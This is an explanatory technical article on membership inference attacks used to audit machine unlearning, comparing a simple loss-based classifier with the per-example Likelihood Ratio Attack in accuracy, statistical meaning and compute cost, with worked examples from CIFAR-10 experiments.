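# Strong and simple membership inference attacks on unlearned models, and what the strong ones cost

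## Unlearning, membership inference and how an attack is scored

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing, from a model's behaviour, whether a given example was in its training data. Auditors use these attacks to test unlearning, because if an attacker can still pick out the examples that a model has supposedly unlearned, the unlearning did not work. Some attacks take seconds and others need hundreds of trained models, and the two kinds often give different results about whether any influence remains.

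### Why anyone wants data out of a model

The best-known reason for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the European Data Protection Board reported in February 2026 that this is one of the rights people exercise most often. The French data protection authority, CNIL, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the right can cover the trained model as well as the dataset, unless the model is anonymous. Retraining is the most effective remedy, but a developer may refuse if the cost would be disproportionate. A developer can in principle refuse a public figure who wants to be removed from a large language model, but is expected to find a solution for someone whose insurance settlement leaks out of a claims model. CNIL adds that if unlearning methods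 improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

Privacy is only one reason to make a model forget data. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) also lists outdated examples, wrong labels, harmful biases and poisoned samples, which somebody planted to corrupt the model. What counts as forgetting depends on the reason. A developer who is removing a bias wants the model to get the forgotten examples wrong as often as possible. For privacy, the error on a person's data should be only as high as if the model had never been trained on it. A conspicuously high error on one photograph reveals that the photograph was once in the training data.

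Deleting the file does not remove an example's influence from a trained model. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each building on the last, so one example affects every step that follows. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the European board commissioned, reviews these obstacles and returns to the simple remedy of deleting the model, dropping the data and training again. This works well for small models but is prohibitively expensive for large ones. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, cite a 2023 estimate of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Retraining also requires that the developer still has the training data.

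### Exact and inexact unlearning

The *original model* is trained on the full training set, which is split into the *forget set*, the examples someone wants removed, and the *retain set*, the rest. An unlearning algorithm turns the original model into the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and is the standard against which the unlearned model is compared. The *test set* holds examples from the same source that were not in the training set.

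Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as a retrained model. The definition refers to distributions because training is random, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Full retraining meets this definition automatically. Sharding, which Shrishak calls the best-known approach, also meets it but takes less compute. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. With 20 equal shards, one request takes about a twentieth of the compute of a full retraining, but 20 requests that fall in different shards take as much as a full retraining. Sharding also leaves each model with less data to learn from.

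Inexact unlearning is a cheaper update to the trained model that approximates retraining. Typical methods fine-tune the model on the retain set, or run training in reverse on the forget set so that the model gets worse there. Most come with no guarantee. Certified methods are the exception. In the definition that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, the following must hold for every set S of possible models:

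Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model in S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. The reference model is one that never trained on the forget set. If it is produced by retraining, and ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say an example was in the training data. The inequality then limits how often the attacker can say so correctly for a given rate of false claims. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who makes the claim wrongly 1% of the time can make it correctly at most 2.7% of the time. Most proofs that a method satisfies the inequality need convex loss functions, roughly those with a single valley, and deep networks do not have them.

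Without a proof, we have to measure how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one. Comparing their weights is a poor way to do this, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and two genuine retraining runs can end with very different weights. Hayes and colleagues therefore compare outputs, and frame the comparison as a game in which someone tries to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

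### The membership game

The game has two players, a challenger and an attacker.

1. The challenger draws a training set and trains the original model.
2. The challenger picks a forget set from the training data and runs the unlearning algorithm on it.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they draw an example from the forget set. On tails, they draw one from the same source that was never in the training data.
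4. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model. They know the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and the source of the data, but not how the coin fell.
5. The attacker answers "forgotten" or "never seen", and wins if the answer is right.

If unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones, the best possible attacker wins half the time.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines ordinary membership inference with the same coin flip but no unlearning. The attacker attacks the original model, and on heads the example comes from anywhere in the training data. A model usually has a low loss (its measure of error) on examples it trained on, so a low loss suggests membership. After unlearning, the loss on a forgotten example may be low, middling or unusually high, so an attacker who has practised only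 on ordinary models will look for the wrong signs.

An evaluation must also specify what the attacker can see. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, allow queries only to the unlearned model, reasonably assuming that a company would release only that one. An attacker who had also queried the original model could compare the two models' answers, and Shrishak warns that this can reveal what was deleted. The game also leaves out the people in the retain set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes them in a three-way version, in which the attacker must classify examples as forgotten, retained or never seen.

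### One rule for all, or one rule each

An attacker practises on *shadow models*, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker picks. The attacker therefore knows whether each example was in a shadow model's training data. When the target is an unlearned model, the attacker must also run the unlearning algorithm on the shadow models.

A *population attack* applies one decision rule to all examples, such as "if the model's confidence in the right label is above 90%, the example was in the training data". Some population attacks, but not all, use shadow models to find the rule. A *per-example attack* builds a separate rule for each example, which requires measuring how models behave on that example when they have unlearned it and when they never saw it. The best-known per-example attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), compares two distributions of shadow-model outputs.

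Judging each example by its own rule makes an attack more accurate because examples differ so much. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and compared the loss on single images with and without that image in the training data. Some images had a low loss either way, while others had a low loss only if the model had trained on them. Suppose that models recognise an ordinary picture of a ship with 95% confidence even if they never saw it, while an odd picture gets 40% from models that never saw it and 60% from models that unlearned it. If an attack labels every picture above 90% confidence as unlearned, it always flags the ship and never the odd picture. Lowering the threshold to 50% classifies the odd picture correctly but still flags the ship every time. The attack needs a separate rule for each picture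 to get both right. These rules require more computation, which *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) cites as a drawback of attacks that work sample by sample.

### Scoring the attacker

An attacker normally gives each example a score and accuses those above some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of forgotten examples they accuse, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of never-seen examples they accuse. Three summaries are common:

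- *Balanced accuracy* is the share of right answers on equal numbers of forgotten and never-seen examples. Guessing gives 50%.
- *AUC* is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random forgotten example scores higher than a random never-seen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack 1.
- *TPR at 1% FPR* is the share of forgotten examples an attacker identifies when the threshold lets them wrongly accuse 1% of the never-seen ones. Guessing gives 1%.

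They can differ greatly. Suppose a model has unlearned the data of 1,000 people and never saw the data of another 1,000. Attacker A identifies 20 of the forgotten people with certainty, gives everyone else a random score, and guesses that the higher-scoring half of the rest were forgotten too. Attacker B has a weak signal about everyone, a yes-or-no answer that is right 50.5% of the time.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
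|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| AUC | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Right answers among the 20 surest accusations | 20 | about 10 |

A and B have the same balanced accuracy, which makes both look harmless, but A has exposed 20 people beyond doubt while B has exposed nobody. The comparison follows one by Carlini and colleagues, who argue that privacy should not be measured as an average. Their experiments also show that an attack can have a higher balanced accuracy without reliably identifying any members. A simple loss threshold reached 60% balanced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should be most reliable, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

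Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too lenient a standard for judging an attack. If 100 forgotten people are mixed with a million who were never in the data, an attack with that rate wrongly flags about 10,000 people, too many for its list to identify anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Measuring rates that low takes many more test examples, and forget sets are often small.

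### What an audit can prove

If unlearning is exact, no attacker can do better than guessing whether an example was forgotten or never seen. One attacker who reliably does better, by any method, refutes the claim that unlearning was exact, provided there are enough trials to rule out luck and the forgotten and never-seen examples come from the same source. If the sources differ, the attacker may only be telling two kinds of picture apart.

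A failed attack establishes far less than a successful one. It shows only that this attacker, with this rule and this many shadow models, found nothing, and another attacker might still succeed. A successful attack is equally good proof whether it is weak or strong, but a failed attack is good evidence of unlearning only if it is strong. Hayes and colleagues argue that the unlearning literature got this wrong for years by testing new methods with population attacks and treating the attacks' failure as the methods' success.

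Sarmasarkar and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with audits that convert an attacker's success into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence. They audited a Hessian-based update whose certificate holds only for convex losses, and on a neural network they obtained a lower bound of 142.5. Since e^142.5 is a number with 62 digits, the guarantee is useless there. For model clipping, another certified method, the bound stayed near zero even when they set the permitted ε to 100,000, a level at which the certificate rules out practically nothing. The method may hide far more than its proof promises, or the attack may have been too weak to detect a leak, and a bound near zero is consistent with both. In a third case, a simpler test made no mistakes in ten runs but still gave a bound of zero, because ten runs were too few to rule out luck.

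Shrishak also objects, rightly, that some well-built models resist membership inference from the start, so an attack's failure after unlearning is no sign of deletion. An auditor can partly address this by running the attack on the original model first. If it fails there, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of deletion. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, go further and describe "illusory forgetting". They argue that forgotten examples look different inside a network from both trained and never-seen ones, so a classifier that learned only to separate trained from never-seen will misjudge them. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the error that grows with this mismatch, which shows that the error can be large but not that it must be. Other kinds of test can mislead too. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes how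 reworded questions and strategic prompts brought back information that standard tests suggested was gone.

Even the strongest attack cannot provide a formal privacy guarantee. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports both AUC and TPR at 1% FPR for its unlearned models, and treats them as measurements of leakage, not as such a guarantee.

### Counting the cost

Hours of computing are hard to compare between studies because hardware and models differ. It is easier to compare how many models the attacker trains, how many unlearning runs they perform, and how many queries they make. An unlearning run applies an unlearning algorithm once to one trained model and one forget set. A query evaluates one model on one example.

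The number of trainings and the number of unlearning runs can differ, because an attacker can copy a trained model and remove a different forget set from each copy. Ten models with fifty forget sets each take ten trainings and 500 unlearning runs. The audits of uncertified methods by Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead trained a new model for every unlearning run. They used 50 runs to calibrate the attack and 10 to evaluate it, for a total of 60 trainings and 60 unlearning runs. Queries usually take the least compute, even when an attacker sends several altered copies of each image to strengthen the signal, as Carlini and colleagues did. The number of queries starts to matter when the target is behind a paid or rate-limited interface.

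The amount of training an attack requires depends on the size of the model as well as the number of shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10 at six minutes each, or about 26 hours in sequence, and used the same 256 for every image in the dataset. At the price cited for GPT-4, training 256 models would cost more than $25 billion.

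## The simple attack: one classifier for all examples

Most unlearning papers test their methods with a population attack that needs only the unlearned model, the forget set and some similar examples the model never saw. Kurmanji and colleagues call their version the "Basic MIA" (membership inference attack). It checks whether the model's loss alone separates forgotten examples from unseen ones.

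### How the Basic MIA works

1. The auditor runs the unlearned model on the forget set and on an equal number of unseen examples of the same class, and records the loss on each. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so it is 0.05 at a probability of 95% and 4.6 at 1%.
2. They clip the losses to between −400 and 400 to remove anomalies.
3. They label the forgotten examples 1 and the unseen ones 0, and fit a logistic regression to part of the data.
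4. They use the fitted classifier to guess the labels of the rest, and average its accuracy over five random splits.

Logistic regression estimates the probability that an example was forgotten from a formula with two fitted numbers, a and b:

Pr[forgotten] = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × loss))

The attacker answers "forgotten" when this probability is above one half. With loss as the only input, this is a cutoff at a loss of −a/b, and the sign of b determines which side counts as forgotten. If the model still retains the forgotten examples, their losses are low and b is negative. If unlearning has gone too far, their losses are high and b is positive. The attack can detect either fault, but when a model retains some forgotten examples and has unusually high losses on others, any single cutoff will miss one of the two groups.

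Authors usually take an accuracy of 50% as a sign that unlearning worked.

### Scores for seven unlearning methods

Kurmanji and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they unlearned all the training pictures of dogs, about 4,000, and in another only 100 of them. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

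| Model | How it was made | All dogs | 100 dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Training from scratch without the forget set | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| Original | No unlearning | 71.1 | 65.3 |
| Finetune | More training on the retain set | 75.6 | 64.0 |
| CF-k | More training on the retain set, last layers only | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| NegGrad+ | Training on the retain set, reversed training on the forget set | 69.6 | 66.7 |
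| EU-k | Last layers reset and retrained on the retain set | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Bad-T | Imitation of a bad model on the forget set | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| SCRUB | Predictions pushed away from the original model's on the forget set, kept close on the retain set | 52.2 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB+R | SCRUB, rewound to an earlier checkpoint if it goes too far | 52.2 | 58.7 |

Finetune and CF-k achieved little or nothing by this measure. SCRUB did well at forgetting the whole class, but when it had to forget only 100 dogs, it made the attack more accurate than no unlearning at all. It had raised the model's error on those dogs too far, to 72%, compared with 29% for the retrained model. Rewinding lowered the attack's accuracy from 78.0% to 58.7%.

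The attack probably missed some information that the EU-k model retained about the 100 dogs it was meant to forget. EU-k's score of 53.0% looks as good as retraining, but the model got only 14% of those dogs wrong, about half the retrained model's rate.

The scores are also noisy. An attacker who guesses on 200 pictures will typically land about 3.5 percentage points from 50% by luck, so the retrained model's 54.0% is not alarming. Smaller forget sets are much worse. When Kurmanji and colleagues unlearned ten pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the attack averaged 45% on the retrained model with a standard deviation of 19 points over ten runs. On the original model it averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 9. A single run at that size tells an auditor almost nothing. (The paper also tests a second network, All-CNN, but its main table appears to swap the columns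 for the two experiments, judging by the appendix.)

The attack sometimes scores almost as low on the original model as on the retrained one, so it cannot show whether an unlearning method has worked. This happened when Kurmanji and colleagues unlearned every photograph of one celebrity in Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity photographs. The attack scored 56% on the original ResNet and 55% on the retrained one, although the original recognised all the forgotten photographs and the retrained model almost none. The original had learned what the celebrity looked like, so it probably did about as well on new photographs of the same person as on the old ones.

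This fits an early finding. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tied the success of membership inference to overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 models overfit more than the best ones because they trained them without data augmentation (random changes to the pictures, such as flips). The simple attack would probably work less well on a better-trained model.

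### The main variants

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, use a threshold on the model's confidence in the right label. They find the threshold that most accurately separates half of the forgotten and unseen examples, then test it on the other half. They do this separately for each class and average the results over 20 random draws. Because the loss is computed from the confidence, this is equivalent to a threshold on the loss. However, Goel and colleagues decide in advance that high confidence always counts as forgotten, so their attack would largely miss the kind of overshooting that produced SCRUB's 78%.

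To make the test harder, they also swapped the labels of some maples and oaks in CIFAR-100, trained a model, unlearned the mislabelled pictures, and measured the model's confidence in the *wrong* label. High confidence is a good sign that the model retains information from those pictures, since little else would lead it to classify a maple as an oak. The attack scored 78% after they fine-tuned the last ten layers of a 110-layer network, and 58% after they fine-tuned the last 50. When they gave pictures random wrong labels instead, the attack did not measure forgetting at all.

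Other variants use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. Hayes and colleagues describe two, one by Golatkar and colleagues and one by Jia and colleagues. Both train a classifier to tell the retain set from the test set, then apply it to the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues compare the result with the same test on a retrained model, which requires one extra training run. Jia and colleagues measure the share of the forget set that the classifier labels as non-training data. *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) also reports this share, but its classifier uses confidence instead of entropy.

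Goel and colleagues object that such a test depends heavily on how good the classifier is. If it labelled everything as non-training data, every unlearning method would get a perfect score. A further weakness is that entropy doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that confidently calls a dog a cat has the same low entropy as one that confidently calls it a dog.

The older design comes from Shokri and colleagues, who fit one classifier to shadow models' outputs on trained and unseen examples. According to Hayes and colleagues, later researchers adapted this to unlearning by using half of the training data for the original model and half for the shadow models, then running the classifier on the unlearned model. This requires training at least one shadow model, and the classifier is still fit only to outputs from ordinary models, not unlearned ones.

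Goel and colleagues argue that when an auditor could use the real model's outputs, shadow models only weaken the test. The one advantage the Basic MIA has even over per-example attacks is that it takes its cutoff, and the direction of the cutoff, from the target model itself, whereas a shadow model gives only an estimate of how the target behaves. Setting the cutoff this way requires knowing which examples were forgotten, which an auditor who holds the forget set knows but an outsider normally would not. Hayes and colleagues also tried the other population attacks and found the Basic MIA the strongest, though a per-example attack generally still beat it.

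### What it costs, and why it became standard

For the 100 forgotten dogs, the Basic MIA takes 200 queries and fits a classifier with two parameters five times. For the whole class it takes at most about 2,000 queries, because the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 dogs. The attacker trains no models and does no unlearning runs beyond the one under test. The threshold of Goel and colleagues needs equally few queries, since the 20 draws can reuse the same outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) reports that one simple attack needs a single query per example. The optional step that takes the most computation is retraining a model for comparison, which researchers who publish a new method usually do anyway.

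In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and found that logistic regression on losses was the most common membership test for unlearning. An obvious reason is that it takes little compute, but the alternatives also have problems. Comparing a model's weights or outputs with those of a single retrained model penalises harmless differences, and the time a model takes to relearn the forget set depends on settings such as the learning rate. Among the existing tests that Goel and colleagues compared, only membership inference avoided both problems.

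The simple attack is still in use. *UNO* (2025) applies a loss threshold to image generators. For one type, diffusion transformers, it reports an AUC close to 0.5 and no significant difference between unlearning methods. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the logistic regression four inputs: loss, entropy, the highest probability, and the gap between the two highest probabilities. More inputs allow a more flexible boundary, but the attacker still uses the same boundary for every example.

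### How a score of 50% can mislead

The forgotten and unseen examples may come from different sources, such as a forget set of cats and a test set of every kind of picture. Kurmanji and colleagues avoid this by taking both from the same class, but people who ask for erasure may differ from others in that class. Suppose their photographs are blurrier than the unseen ones. A model retrained without them would have higher losses on the blurry photographs, and the attack might score 70% against it. If the attack scored only 50% against an unlearned model, that model would be handling the blurry photographs as well as the sharper ones, which suggests that it still remembers them. The right target would be 70%. Goel and colleagues therefore suggest using the attack's score against an exactly unlearned model as the reference. They add that the score can be slightly above 50% even after perfect unlearning,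 because the classifier may pick up accidental differences between the two sets.

A low average can also hide people who are badly exposed. The attack would score the 52.2% it gets against SCRUB on the whole dog class if 4.4% of the forgotten dogs, about 176 pictures, had losses unlike those of any unseen dog and the rest were indistinguishable from unseen ones. It would get the same score from a faint signal spread over all 4,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that on an ordinary model, a single loss cutoff can establish with confidence only that a high-loss example was *not* in the training data. After unlearning, even that conclusion is unsafe, because the method may have raised a forgotten example's loss too much.

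Grimes and colleagues found that papers almost always report accuracy or recall (the share of forgotten examples that the attacker identifies), both of which are averages. An auditor would need only the same losses to calculate the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. But with 100 unseen pictures, a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false positive.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns that even if a membership inference attack fails on one person's data today, that data may become vulnerable once other people have theirs removed. An attacker could even choose which other examples to have unlearned in order to expose a particular person.

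The most avoidable problem is that researchers can adjust an unlearning method's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, until the simple attack scores 50%. Grimes and colleagues ran 100 trials for each method, looking for settings that brought the attack close to 50% and kept the model accurate. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) goes further and builds a simulated auditor of this simple kind into the unlearning method. SCRUB's rewinding, a milder case, picks the checkpoint at which the error on the forget set is closest to the error on unseen examples of the same class. This makes the two groups look alike on average, which tends to lower the score of a one-cutoff attack whether or not the model has forgotten each example.

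The best of 100 noisy scores from tuning is also likely to overstate how well the method works. Grimes and colleagues report that success against the logistic regression attack did not necessarily carry over to stronger attacks. They also note that tuning against a compute-heavy per-example attack could be extremely slow, since each new setting would require rerunning unlearning on the shadow models.

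## LiRA for unlearning: a separate test for each example

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) runs a separate statistical test for each example instead of applying one cutoff to all of them. Carlini and colleagues designed it for ordinary models, and Kurmanji and colleagues were the first to adapt it to unlearning. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that newer attacks do better with little compute, but none beats LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models.

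### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an attacker has a trained model and a picture of a dog. Either the model trained on the picture or it did not. Because training is random, each hypothesis allows for many possible models. Let Q_in be the distribution of models trained on random datasets that include the picture, and Q_out the distribution of models trained on random datasets without it. The attacker calculates how much better the first hypothesis explains the model:

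Λ = p(model | Q_in) / p(model | Q_out)

A ratio of 3 means that training with the picture is three times as likely to produce this model as training without it. The attacker answers "member" when the ratio is above a chosen threshold. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

Nobody can calculate this ratio for a neural network, because it would require a probability distribution over millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with one number, its confidence in the picture's correct label. The lemma then guarantees only that the test is the best of those based on that number, so an attacker who used more information could do better.

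### Estimating the two distributions

Raw confidences are hard to work with because they bunch up near 0 and 1. The attacker spreads them out with the logit function:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 50% gives a score of 0, 90% gives 2.2, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9. On this scale the scores of different models on one picture roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell curve. Raw confidences and losses do not. The attack then has four steps:

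1. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models train on any given picture.
2. They record each shadow model's score on the picture.
3. They fit one Gaussian to the scores from models that trained on the picture and another to the scores from models that did not. This takes two means and two standard deviations.
4. They query the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at the target's score by the height of the second.

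The attacker can use the same shadow models for every picture in the dataset and only has to repeat the last three steps for each one. The attacker doesn't need any of the target's training data. When Carlini and colleagues trained shadow models on separate data from the same source, the attack worked just as well.

Fitting a Gaussian reduces the number of models the attacker needs. Without it, they could count how many of the models that never saw the picture score as high as the target, but with 256 such models the lowest false-positive rate they could aim for is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. A fitted curve extends beyond the observed scores, so they can aim for lower rates. Carlini and colleagues used one to match an earlier attack that didn't assume a Gaussian, with 400 times fewer models. But the curve can fit badly, especially after unlearning.

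They measured what each part of the attack contributes on CIFAR-10 by adding the parts one at a time to a simple loss threshold:

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all examples | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each example | 1.7% |
| Logit scores instead of losses | 1.9% |
| Gaussians instead of a threshold halfway between the means | 5.6% |
| Queries on flipped and shifted copies of the picture | 8.4% |

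Separate thresholds help, but the largest gains come from the last two steps. The Gaussians account for the spread of the scores as well as their averages, which matters most when the attacker must keep false accusations rare. Most of this improvement doesn't show up in balanced accuracy, which was 59.4% for the simple threshold and 63.8% for the full attack.

The gains taper off above 64 shadow models. With fewer, the attack quickly gets worse, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of a standard deviation. An attacker with few models does better by estimating a separate mean for each example but sharing the standard deviations across all examples. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that a reliable estimate for a single example takes many shadow models, sometimes more than an auditor can feasibly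 train.

### The change for unlearning

An auditor of unlearning wants to tell a forgotten example from one the model never saw. The second distribution can stay as it is, but the first must now come from models that trained on the example and then unlearned it. Hayes and colleagues write a model from this new distribution as

U(A(D ∪ {z}), z)

Here A is the training algorithm, D a random dataset, z the example and U the unlearning algorithm. The attacker adds z to D, trains a model, and then unlearns z.

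Without this change, the attack can fail almost completely. Suppose that on one picture, models score 5 on average if they trained on it, 2 if they trained on it and then unlearned it, and 1 if they never trained on it, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary LiRA compares 5 with 1 and puts the cutoff halfway between them, at 3. About 98% of the models that unlearned the picture score below 3, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that they never trained on it. The adapted attack compares 2 with 1 and puts the cutoff at 1.5.

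The attacker must use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the developer, which is why *WARP* (2025) calls this an adaptive attack, one tailored to each method. An auditor would normally know these details, but an outsider might not. A wrong guess about the type of network or the optimizer usually weakens ordinary LiRA only slightly, but a wrong guess about the unlearning method could weaken the attack much more, because one method may leave a forgotten picture's score high while another pushes it far below normal. Hayes and colleagues defend the strong assumption that the attacker knows the method and settings by arguing that most unlearning papers never specify what kind of attacker they are defending against.

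The basic algorithm unlearns one example at a time. In experiments the forget set is usually larger, partly because some unlearning methods work badly on very small sets. The distribution for a forgotten example then also depends on which other examples the attacker unlearns with it, so the attacker has to vary these too.

### A worked example

Take the picture from above, with a mean score of 2 for models that unlearned it, 1 for models that never saw it, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. These correspond to confidences of about 88% and 73%. The attacker queries the target model and gets a score of 1.8, or a confidence of 86%. The standard deviations are equal, so the constants in the two Gaussians cancel:

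Λ = e^(−(1.8 − 2)² / (2 × 0.5²)) / e^(−(1.8 − 1)² / (2 × 0.5²)) = e^(−0.08) / e^(−1.28) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

If the picture was equally likely to be forgotten or never seen, as in the membership game, the probability that it was forgotten is

Λ / (Λ + 1) = 3.3 / 4.3 ≈ 0.77

The answer depends on that assumption. If only one candidate picture in ten had been in the forget set, the same score would give a probability of 0.27.

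The ratio is above 1 whenever the score is above 1.5, halfway between the two means. Each mean lies one standard deviation from this cutoff, so the attacker is right 84% of the time. Jälkö and colleagues also give a formula for the AUC of two Gaussians:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For this picture the AUC is 0.92, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 37%.

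Now add a second, easier picture, with means of 5 and 4 and the same standard deviation. The best cutoff for it is 4.5.

| Rule | Right on first picture | Right on second picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, 1.5 and 4.5 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| One shared cutoff, 1.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% |

The shared cutoff fails on the second picture because nearly every model scores above 1.5 on it, whether or not the model was ever trained on it. No other single cutoff classifies more than 67% of cases correctly on average. With a shared cutoff that allows only 1% false positives, the attacker would find 24% of the forgotten cases, all involving the second picture, compared with 37% for each picture with separate cutoffs.

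A population attack with a more flexible rule could do nearly as well here. Classifying scores between 1.5 and 3 and scores above 4.5 as "forgotten" would be correct about 83% of the time. But this works only because the two pictures' scores hardly overlap. With thousands of pictures, a score of 1.8 would be a sign of forgetting for some and of never having been seen for others, and no rule based on the score alone could distinguish the two cases.

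LiRA also detects unlearning that has gone too far. Suppose models that unlearned a third picture score −1 on average and models that never saw it score 1. A low score then makes it more likely that the picture was unlearned, so LiRA reverses its rule for that picture alone, whereas the Basic MIA has to use the same direction for the whole forget set.

The attack can also work when the averages match. Suppose both kinds of model score 1 on average, but the standard deviation is 1 after unlearning and 0.5 for models that never saw the picture. Scores far from 1 in either direction are then more likely after unlearning. The attacker would answer "forgotten" for scores below 0.32 or above 1.68, and would be right 66% of the time. An unlearning method that adjusts only the average error on the forget set, as SCRUB's rewinding does, can leave such differences.

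### The first use on unlearned models

Kurmanji and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 models that had to unlearn 200 random pictures of dogs from CIFAR-10. They trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the training set. The paper reports that, for each unlearning method, they unlearned 10,000 different sets of 200 dog pictures from each shadow model. For each picture, they picked 256 models that had unlearned it and 256 that had never been trained on it, and fitted the two Gaussians.

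They attacked five target models for each unlearning method, each with a different random seed and forget set. To imitate SCRUB+R with less computation, they ran plain SCRUB without rewinding and kept only the runs whose error on the forget set was within 0.1 of the error on unseen images of dogs.

SCRUB+R resisted the attack best, in AUC and at low false-positive rates. NegGrad+ also did well. CF-k, which only fine-tunes the last layers, usually left the forgotten dog images as exposed as in the original model. EU-k, which retrains those layers from scratch, sometimes reduced the exposure slightly.

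The result for EU-k is the most informative because the Basic MIA had made it look as good as retraining. EU-k's low error on the forgotten dogs had already suggested that it was worse, and LiRA supports this. However, the two experiments used different amounts of training data and different forget sets, so the change of attack may not explain all of the difference between their results. The evidence at low false-positive rates is also limited, because each target model has only 200 forgotten dogs and a single dog changes the true-positive rate by half a percentage point.

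Kurmanji and colleagues again trained their models without data augmentation, to match earlier unlearning papers, and they acknowledge that the overfitted original models were easy to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez found that combining several techniques against overfitting, including augmentation, weakens LiRA considerably without making the model less accurate. The forgotten dog images were therefore probably easier to identify than they would be in a well-trained model, and the unlearning methods might compare differently on such a model.

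Good training does not remove the risk, however. Carlini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with augmentation, and LiRA still identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. They also found one model that was 100 times more vulnerable than another with the same gap between training and test accuracy, so an auditor cannot judge the risk from overfitting alone.

### Counting the runs

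If an attacker trains S shadow models and unlearns K forget sets from each, the attack takes S trainings and S × K unlearning runs. Measured in full retrainings, the total is

S + S × K / r

where r is how many times faster one unlearning run is than retraining. With 256 shadow models and 10,000 runs on each, Kurmanji and colleagues' design comes to 256 trainings and 2.56 million unlearning runs for every method they tested. Grimes and colleagues, who arrive at the same count, call such an evaluation impractical for even moderately large models or datasets.

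Kurmanji and colleagues also timed each method against retraining when it had to forget 100 dogs. SCRUB was about 7.4 times faster. Dividing 2.56 million by 7.4 gives the equivalent of roughly 345,000 retrainings to test SCRUB alone. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Times faster than retraining | Rough cost of 2.56 million runs, in retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 7.4 | 345,000 |
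| CF-k | 3.2 | 808,000 |
| NegGrad+ | 3.0 | 865,000 |
| EU-k | 1.3 | 2,000,000 |

This calculation is rough because the timings come from a smaller forget set and from models trained on more data. The 256 trainings barely affect the total. If each training took six minutes, as it did for Carlini and colleagues, the runs for SCRUB would take about four years one after another.

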